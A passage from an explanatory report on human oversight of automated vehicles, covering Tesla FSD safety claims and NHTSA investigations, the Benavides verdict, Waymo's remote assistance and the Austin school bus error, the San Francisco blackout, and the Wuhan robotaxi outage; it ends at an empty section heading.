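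The comparison with the US average is the weakest part. That average includes old cars without emergency braking, and Tesla estimates it from government statistics but measures its own cars directly. A manually driven Tesla with active safety features goes three times as far between major collisions as the average car. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that FSD goes about three times as far as those Teslas, compared with nine times as far as the average car, and that nobody has independently audited the numbers.

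Even the threefold difference may not be due to FSD. Drivers choose when to use it and may use it more on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. About 40% of all miles driven with FSD since its launch have been in cities. If that share also held over the past year, 70% of manual miles were in cities, and city miles were four times as dangerous as motorway miles, FSD would appear 1.4 times as safe as manual driving even if it had no effect. With the same fourfold difference in danger, the ratio would reach only 1.8 even if every manual mile were in a city, so road type probably explains part of the gap but not all of it.

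Drivers may also switch FSD off in heavy rain or at a junction they know it handles badly. If they crash more than five seconds later, the crash counts as manual. Without data on weather, road and driver for each mile, outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining difference is a safety benefit.

Tesla has measured the car and its supervisor together. In the launch video for version 15, Tesla calls FSD "9x safer than a human", but a human was supervising during every mile behind that figure. To show that the software and the supervisor complement each other, Tesla would also need to show how the same software performs on the same roads with nobody correcting it.

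Tesla also claims that version 15 improves the "critical intervention rate" by 25 times, but it doesn't define a critical intervention or give a baseline. If the claim is true, the improvement could outweigh a good deal of inattention. Suppose drivers used to correct 90% of the system's errors and now correct only half. The share they miss rises fivefold, but the system makes 25 times fewer errors, so uncorrected errors still fall by four-fifths. But if drivers used to correct 98% of errors and now correct none, uncorrected errors double.

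### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that can order recalls, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of crashes into vehicles at emergency scenes. By the time it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the crash.

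An attentive driver would usually have had time to react in those 59 crashes, but NHTSA also faulted Autopilot. It concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how widely they could use it, and that this left a gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do. Preventing misuse that a manufacturer can foresee is partly a design problem.

In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on drivers who used Autopilot's steering feature on roads other than motorways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention could temporarily lose access to the feature.

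NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall in April 2024. Updated cars had continued to crash, and part of the remedy was optional and easy for a driver to reverse. The inquiry was still open in 2025. Victor and colleagues' results suggest a further problem, since better reminders can bring a driver's eyes back to the road without changing what the driver expects the car to do.

### The Full Self-Driving investigations

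NHTSA has since opened two investigations of FSD. The first, from October 2024, concerns fog, sun glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. Tesla began to abandon radar in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage in March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor conditions or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla had begun work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

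To supervise well, a driver needs information that only the system has, such as whether fog has left the car unable to see. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene. NHTSA asked why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked how many seconds pass between the first sign of poor visibility, the alert and the system switching off.

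In the same letter, investigators list 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and ask whether each implies more automation than the system has. When an owner asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk replied: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso with the seat reclined and the steering wheel out of reach. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla argues it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. Tesla has given those warnings, but an owner who also sees Musk's statements may reasonably wonder which message Tesla means. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

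The second investigation, which began in October 2025, concerns cars that drove through red lights or onto the wrong side of the road. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Reuters (2025) counted 58 reports at the start, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and Ott gives a total of 62 by December. Many of the drivers in accidents said they had received no warning. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for some of Tesla's answers to 23 February. Both investigations appear to still be open.

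A driver supervising the car may have little time to intervene at a red light. At 50 km/h, a car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop. If it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12 metres. A driver who expects gentle braking can't tell that the car has failed to brake until it is 32 metres from the line, and has to be braking hard by the time it is 12 metres away. The car covers the 20 metres in between in about 1.4 seconds. In that time the driver has to notice that the car hasn't braked, decide that it has made a mistake and reach the pedal. A cautious driver could brake earlier every time, but would then be driving the car rather than supervising it.

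Outsiders have little material to check what happened in individual crashes. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 public documents in the visibility investigation are either redacted by Tesla or are Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also found redactions in the federal crash records.

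The fact that a system was on during a crash also does not mean that it was at fault. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Texas in June 2026, federal investigators said that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026).

### Benavides v. Tesla

The driver's foot was also on the accelerator in the case that led to the best-known verdict against Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

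Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he had taken his eyes off the road and overridden the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

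McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and the jury gave him two-thirds of the fault. But the jurors rejected the idea that his failure to supervise cleared Tesla, which had designed the supervision, so he did not become the moral crumple zone that Tesla's defence would have made him. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, a court convicted only the operator. The difference is partly legal, because a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to decide whether one defendant is guilty. The McGee verdict doesn't bind juries in other cases, which will involve different drivers and newer software.

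### A right of veto under UN Regulation 171

US manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA usually steps in after a problem appears. In Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle rules, an authority must approve a system before it goes on sale. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets requirements for driver assistance, including checks on the driver's hands and eyes. An amendment also covers manoeuvres that the system starts by itself.

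The driver doesn't have to request or confirm a lane change of this kind. According to Futurium's *Who Is in Control*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, the car must give a continuous visual warning, with a sound or vibration, for at least three seconds before it moves sideways. The driver can reject the manoeuvre in that time or override it later, and remains responsible for the outcome.

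Three seconds is much shorter than the 8 to 10 that a driver needs for a comfortable takeover, but a veto is easier because the driver should already be watching the road and only has to decide whether to stop one manoeuvre. At 100 km/h the car travels 83 metres in three seconds. That may be enough time for a driver who checked the mirror a moment ago, but not for one who has to look up, find the motorcycle and work out how fast it is approaching.

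The choice between a veto and a confirmation matters most when the driver does nothing. A car that needs confirmation stays in its lane, while one that gives the driver only a veto changes lanes, as if an inattentive driver had agreed. If one in 100 lane changes the system starts is dangerous, and drivers fail to react to one in ten of those, then with a veto, one dangerous lane change goes ahead for every 1,000 that the system starts. Confirmation would prevent these only if drivers checked before they agreed, and someone who has confirmed 99 harmless lane changes may well confirm the hundredth out of habit.

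## Remote assistance at Waymo and Tesla, and the Austin school bus error

When a driverless taxi's software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a person in an office, sometimes on another continent. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied by letter. They described the remote assistants' work in some detail, but none would say how often their vehicles need help.

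### One request, step by step

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 vehicles in six US cities at the time. Its staff provide remote assistance, and Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its assistants don't watch the cars for signs of trouble, as test drivers and Tesla owners have to. They wait for a car to contact them. A request goes roughly like this:

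1. The software encounters something ambiguous. It may send a request even when it could confidently proceed without help.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that kind of question.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers. An easy request might be to check whether the car is empty or clean, and a harder one to suggest a path around an obstacle.
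4. In the meantime the car keeps driving, or stays where it is, and continues to analyse its surroundings. According to Waymo, it resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers.
5. If an answer arrives in time, the software compares it with current conditions, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. The assistant goes back into the pool and takes the next request from any car in the fleet.

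All this takes "a matter of seconds" on average. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited for a cyclist to cross before continuing.

Other companies explain more about what their remote staff see. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and they can see what the vehicle intends to do next. Motional's staff get the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, it stops and sends a proposed plan with its request for help. The remote assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past the blockage.

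Motional also says about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now, because its software has become better at driving around them. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total number has fallen.

If no remote assistant answers a vehicle's request for help, the vehicle should still be safe. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, makes this an explicit safety requirement, and says a lorry that gets no answer would do something like pull off the motorway. A remote assistant therefore has a very different job from the driver of a Level 3 car, who must respond within seconds. An assistant who doesn't answer should only delay the vehicle, but a wrong answer can still put someone in danger.

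### When advice becomes remote driving

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, gives its remote staff more power. They can change the car's path or destination, restart its systems and move it a short way forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can also drive it directly. They may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to arrive.

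Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If one of its cars has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained assistant can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. The assistant chooses when the car moves and at what angle, which is some of a driver's work, though Waymo doesn't count it as remote driving. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

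The distinction matters because the connection has a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the replies, cites Stefan Neumeier and colleagues' *Teleoperation* (2019) for the claim that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels almost 9 metres at 65 mph, 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph, and about 27 centimetres at 2 mph. The low speed limits therefore make the delay much more manageable, although a car travelling 1.3 metres can still hit a pedestrian standing in front of the bumper.

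Markey's letter asked for the average and the worst delay, and his office followed up with several companies:

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
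| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Median of 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla is the only company that told Markey its staff could drive its vehicles, and it didn't provide a delay.

Remote driving also raises the question of when a human should be able to override the vehicle's limits. Aurora gives remote staff no access to the steering, brakes or accelerator, which it says also keeps hackers from driving its lorries. But a vehicle that rejects good advice stays stuck until somebody arrives in person. Tesla's remote staff can get a stuck vehicle moving sooner, but they can also make steering mistakes. The software must first grant them access, and it limits their speed and acceleration.

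All seven companies say that their vehicles would ignore any advice that breached their limits for preventing collisions. Rules about how to drive are a different sort of limit, because they sometimes need an exception, for instance when a fallen tree blocks the only legal lane. May Mobility's assistants can approve manoeuvres that take a vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior", although the software must still validate them. This seems a reasonable way to divide authority, since people are often good at recognising exceptions. But some driving rules, including the one about stopped school buses, exist because a vehicle may not see a danger until it is too late.

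### Seventy assistants for three thousand vehicles

Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time. About half are in the United States and half in the Philippines. Only US staff respond to collisions, talk to the police or do other complex emergency work.

That is one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people can give 8,400 answers an hour, or nearly three per vehicle. This may be plenty on an ordinary day, but if 600 cars send a request at the same moment, the last one waits four minutes before anyone looks at it. A power cut that switches off traffic lights across a city can cause such a surge, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Capacity conflict therefore depends less on the average number of requests than on how many arrive at once.

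Companies can plan for this. Zoox watches how busy its staff are and says it will call in more people, move work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service if necessary. Waymo can reassign work automatically when a centre fails. Neither company says how many simultaneous requests it could handle.

Markey's office especially criticises Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, because their connection is slower and they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. The extra delay is 0.1 seconds, which matters little in an exchange that takes several seconds, provided that the car avoids collisions by itself. The objection about licences is stronger, because a Philippine driving test is unlikely to cover Texan school bus law, so these assistants depend on Waymo's training to learn it. Waymo says it teaches them local road rules and retrains all its assistants every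 six months.

Working conditions also vary. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether assistants make more mistakes late in a shift, though a steady flow of short tasks should be easier to concentrate on than an empty road. US federal rules set no standards for this work, whereas German law defines the duties of a remote supervisor.

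### "No": Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop, because no barrier divided the road.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, mainly from video. An empty Waymo heading east was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance its question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car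 behind followed it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant got the answer wrong. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame, but neither seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and should still have seen a bus with its stop arms out even with a delay of a few seconds. Passing cars may have blocked the view for a moment. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because it combines two questions. An assistant could answer "No" because the vehicle isn't a school bus or because its signals are off, and the car can't distinguish between them.

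Waymo says its software rejects suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions. That safeguard works well for paths because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. But this assistant supplied a fact, which the car had requested because its software was uncertain, so the car had little basis for rejecting the answer. Its sensors could confirm that the road ahead was empty, but the law requires drivers to wait even when the road looks empty, since a child may step out from behind the bus.

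### Applying the break-even condition

The Austin car seems to have made the right decision before the human's error reversed it. In the earlier formula, oversight helps when p × h > (1 − p) × f, if all mistakes are equally bad. Here p is the chance that the car is wrong to stay stopped, h is the chance that an assistant correctly tells it to go, and f is the chance that an assistant wrongly tells it to go.

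Suppose half of the buses that prompt a request for assistance have their signals off, and assistants answer correctly 99% of the time. Then p is 0.5, h is 0.99 and f is 0.01. The left side is 0.495 and the right side is 0.005, so the assistants look very useful.

However, an assistant who wrongly sends the car on makes a far worse mistake than a car that wrongly stays stopped. The car then drives past children who are getting on a bus, whereas a needless wait only takes a little of someone's time. With these figures, the assistants do more harm than good if an illegal pass is more than 99 times as bad as a needless wait. If a needless wait lasts 30 seconds, 99 of them add up to about 50 minutes. Most people would surely accept that much delay, spread over 99 trips, to keep one car from passing a bus while children board. Even with assistants who are right 99.9% of the time, the break-even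 point is only a little over eight hours of delay.

In the earlier example of a supervising driver, including the costs made human oversight look better. In Austin it has the opposite effect.

This calculation assumes that the car would have waited if no assistant had answered. The NTSB doesn't say what it would have done, and Waymo cars had driven past other school buses because of their own software. An assistant who answers "Yes" might prevent such a violation. A sensible design could keep this benefit by letting any assistant hold the car but requiring a second one to agree before the car passes a possible school bus. A car would occasionally wait longer behind a bus with faulty lights, which is a small drawback.

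### The software fault behind earlier violations

Four months before the assistant's error, Waymo cars were passing school buses for a different reason. The software lets a car move out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

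Waymo describes this fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The fault could occur without any mistake by a remote assistant. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault and says it caused no collisions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known violation caused by the fault |
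| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a correction in every affected car |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant wrongly answers "No" in Austin |
| 14 January | A Waymo passes another Austin school bus, on a special-needs route |
| 25 March | A Waymo passes a further Austin school bus |
| 6 November | NHTSA begins a review of whether the recall worked |

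NHTSA acted after a television report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of a bus and down its other side while children were getting off.

The Austin school district went on to document 19 violations. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to ask whether the company had done so. Waymo refused the district's request, according to *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* by Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about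 30 years. Koopman notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to keep away from the buses.

By January 2026 the district's count had reached about two dozen, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. The NTSB later added the March incident to that investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

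NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) on 3 December, almost six weeks before the error on East Oltorf Street. The agency asked what part remote assistance played around stopped school buses, and what criteria an assistant or the software used to decide that a car could proceed.

The new review covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

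The correction stopped the software from giving priority to getting out of the bus's way. It may have fixed that fault but left others in place. It would not prevent a car from acting on an assistant's wrong answer, so at least one of the later violations called for changes to how Waymo asks its questions and what a car may do with the reply. The causes of most of the other violations are not yet public.

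Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera or witness records it. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry automatic enforcement cameras, whereas reports in Atlanta depend on a witness.

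### Are people any better at stopping for school buses?

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they broke the law perhaps ten times as often as human drivers did. Both claims could be true, because a car that passes a bus illegally may still brake for a child faster than a person would.

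Human drivers set a low standard. Five of them passed the bus on East Oltorf Street during a single stop. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a 2025 survey that estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes a year in the United States. But both that number and Austin's two dozen violations are hard to interpret without knowing how often drivers or Waymos responded correctly to a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for this figure for each of its cars.

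Koopman also argues that a person who broke this law dozens of times would probably lose their licence. The comparison is a little unfair because Waymo's fleet does as much driving as thousands of people, but unlike those people, its cars share the same software. Once Waymo knew that one version was repeating a violation across the fleet, it could prevent many more by keeping its cars away from school buses for a few hours a day. Koopman proposes a points system that would take this decision away from the company by forcing a fleet to stand down or keeping it out of certain conditions.

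### What Waymo's crash record measures

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than its school bus record. In February 2026 the company told Markey that, over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the number estimated for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. In December 2025 NPR reported similar figures from Waymo, including 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR also reported that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

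Although these figures come from Waymo itself, they are better evidence than Tesla has for Full Self-Driving. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places, and its cars have no driver on board who could switch the system off before a difficult junction. Waymo also doesn't ask NHTSA to keep its written accounts of crashes confidential.

The figures also measure the software and the remote staff together. Every one of those miles was driven by a car that could ask for help, so the figures can't show how safe the cars would be without it. The software probably prevents most of the crashes that are avoided, because an assistant who needs several seconds to respond can't stop a car from hitting someone. But assistants may keep some dangerous situations from developing, for instance by guiding a car out of a confusing roadworks site, and they can also cause one, as happened in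 Austin.

Remote assistants also help after a crash. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car braked without human help, so remote assistance did not affect how hard it hit the child. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Another limitation is that the 127 million miles combine many versions of the software. Koopman notes that if the school bus violations were new in autumn 2025, the earlier miles were driven by different software and didn't predict them. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week that autumn, so a rare but serious fault that lasted two months would have affected only a small part of the total and might barely have changed the average. None of the school bus violations counts as a crash, so they don't appear in the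 comparison.

### Should companies say how often their cars ask for help?

The companies give several reasons for keeping the number secret. Waymo calls it a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to grow. May Mobility says that its rate changes constantly and that comparisons would mislead because companies count requests differently. Waymo also argues that the number of requests is a weak indicator of how well its cars drive, since a car may send a request as a precaution and usually resolves the situation before anyone responds.

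Markey's office replies that companies that make bold claims about safety and autonomy should disclose how much they depend on people. Otherwise the public can't tell whether a car is driving itself or getting constant help.

Staffing figures don't show how often remote assistants answer requests from Waymo's cars. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, during which the cars drive about four million miles, or 340 miles for each hour of an assistant's time. Waymo's disclosures are compatible with each assistant giving one answer an hour, which is one answer every 340 miles. They are also compatible with each assistant spending half the time answering, at 15 seconds per answer, which is one answer every three miles.

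Waymo is right that a raw count of requests would be a poor measure. A company could improve its score by making its cars request help less often in uncertain situations, which might be dangerous. Frequent requests also don't prove that a car isn't autonomous. A car that requests advice every few miles still meets the definition of Level 4 if it can always stop safely without that advice.

But besides a count, Markey's letter asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would leave out requests that the car resolves by itself, which answers Waymo's main objection. Regulators could address May Mobility's objection by setting a common definition. The concern about competitors is more reasonable, but it justifies publishing the figures late or giving them to NHTSA in confidence, not withholding them altogether.

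The most useful safety figure would be how often assistants are wrong. Waymo must have some idea, because it says it measures the correctness and speed of their answers. It also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake. That may remove careless people, but it doesn't fix badly worded questions, and assistants judged partly on speed have a reason not to check their answers. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, including its training and daily operations, and confirmed that it followed industry best practice, which is useful to know but doesn't replace an error rate.

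Senator Edward J. Markey plans a bill that would set standards for remote assistants' locations, delays and qualifications, and would require companies to report on the assistants' work (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Rules on location and delay would probably not have prevented the Austin error, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus's stop arms stayed out the whole time. Reporting requirements could do more if they covered wrong answers as well as requests, because regulators could then find out which questions assistants often get wrong before a car acts on another wrong answer.

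## The San Francisco blackout and the authority of emergency services

Remote assistance works well when only a few cars need help at a time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars sent so many requests for help that the company's staff couldn't keep up. Some of the stopped cars got in the way of firefighters and an ambulance, and the city's emergency services had no quick way to move them.

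### From the power cut to the pause

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. They can do this alone, but they sometimes sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and late answers added to the congestion.

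The mayor, Daniel Lurie, spent part of the evening texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. Their messages appear in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article. Together with a report by Lightsource on calls to 311, the city's complaints line, they give this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
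|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | The blackout starts, and moments later someone reports a stalled Waymo at a dark junction |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city |
| 5:46 p.m. | Lurie tells Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire |
| 6 p.m. | Waymo pauses its service |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana tells Lurie that all the locations he reported are clear, and apologises that nobody told him sooner |

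ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025) puts the start of the outage earlier, at about 1:09 p.m. On either account, Waymo kept its service running for at least three and a half hours after the power failed. Mayor Lurie later said he had phoned Mawakana to ask that Waymo take its cars off the road immediately. During the outage, he was also passing on the locations of individual taxis.

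In March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. Waymo staff, tow trucks and, in two cases, first responders had to retrieve more than 60 cars.

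SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 cars stalled. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, instead reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One car could stop several times, so the number of cars may have been much lower. The 7,000 signal crossings are less impressive given that there was about one long stoppage for every four or five crossings, although ordinary traffic jams may have caused some of the stoppages.

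First responders couldn't get through to Waymo either. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, said her staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests for help from its cars had also slowed the hotline. Those requests therefore made it harder for first responders to direct the cars.

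Waymo apologised and accepted responsibility for the communication failures, but wouldn't tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic. The supervisors had little power to make it answer, because state agencies hold most of the authority to regulate Waymo.

### A worked example of the queue

Capacity conflict can appear within minutes, as a simple example shows. The figures are illustrative, except for the 70 assistants, which is the number Waymo gives.

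Suppose each assistant takes 20 seconds to answer a request. The 70 assistants can then answer 210 requests a minute. On a normal day, each of 2,500 cars sends a request every 30 minutes, so about 83 requests arrive each minute and the assistants are busy only 40% of the time.

Now suppose a blackout hits one city, and 800 cars there each start sending a request every 3 minutes. Together they send about 267 requests a minute, while the other 1,700 cars still send about 57. The total is about 323, so the backlog grows by about 113 requests a minute.

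The queue can't keep growing that fast, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. It settles at about 440 waiting cars, when an answer takes a little over two minutes to arrive. About 110 of those cars are in other cities, where the lights are still on but the cars depend on the same assistants.

The wait also rises sharply when each answer takes longer. If the scenes are confusing and an assistant needs 40 seconds instead of 20, the wait rises from about two minutes to almost ten. The example also leaves out that stopped cars can block one another. A car that gets its answer may still be unable to move because another Waymo is waiting in front of it.

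Average staffing is a poor guide to such a day, because a blackout makes hundreds of cars need help at the same time. If cars needed help independently of one another, the number of requests per minute would average 83, with a standard deviation of about 9 (the square root of 83). A minute with 210 requests would then be 14 standard deviations above the average, so a manager looking at ordinary weeks might conclude that 70 assistants were far too many.

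Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads. In an article reproduced by LexisNexis, he argued that regulators should require companies to prove they could handle an earthquake.

### The cars that stopped in Wuhan

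In San Francisco, the cars could reach Waymo, but too few people were free to answer. A fleet in Wuhan, China, seems to have lost its connection to its operator. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the road. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes this as the first mass shutdown of robotaxis reported in China.

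Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. One saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, and left the car after nobody came. Others waited nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries.

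The police blamed a system failure without explaining it. A Chinese commentary published in July, iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, and that several other vehicles rear-ended them. If that is right, each car did what its designers intended when it entered a minimal risk condition. But stopping in place can be dangerous when a hundred cars do it on busy roads, even if it makes sense for one car on a quiet street.

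China suspended robotaxi permits for several months after the incidents. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that they were available again by late July. Two weeks earlier, most of Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan were still under covers in car parks, according to iFeng. A draft national safety standard, completed in June, would require an automated vehicle to cope by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

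### More staff, more autonomy or an early withdrawal

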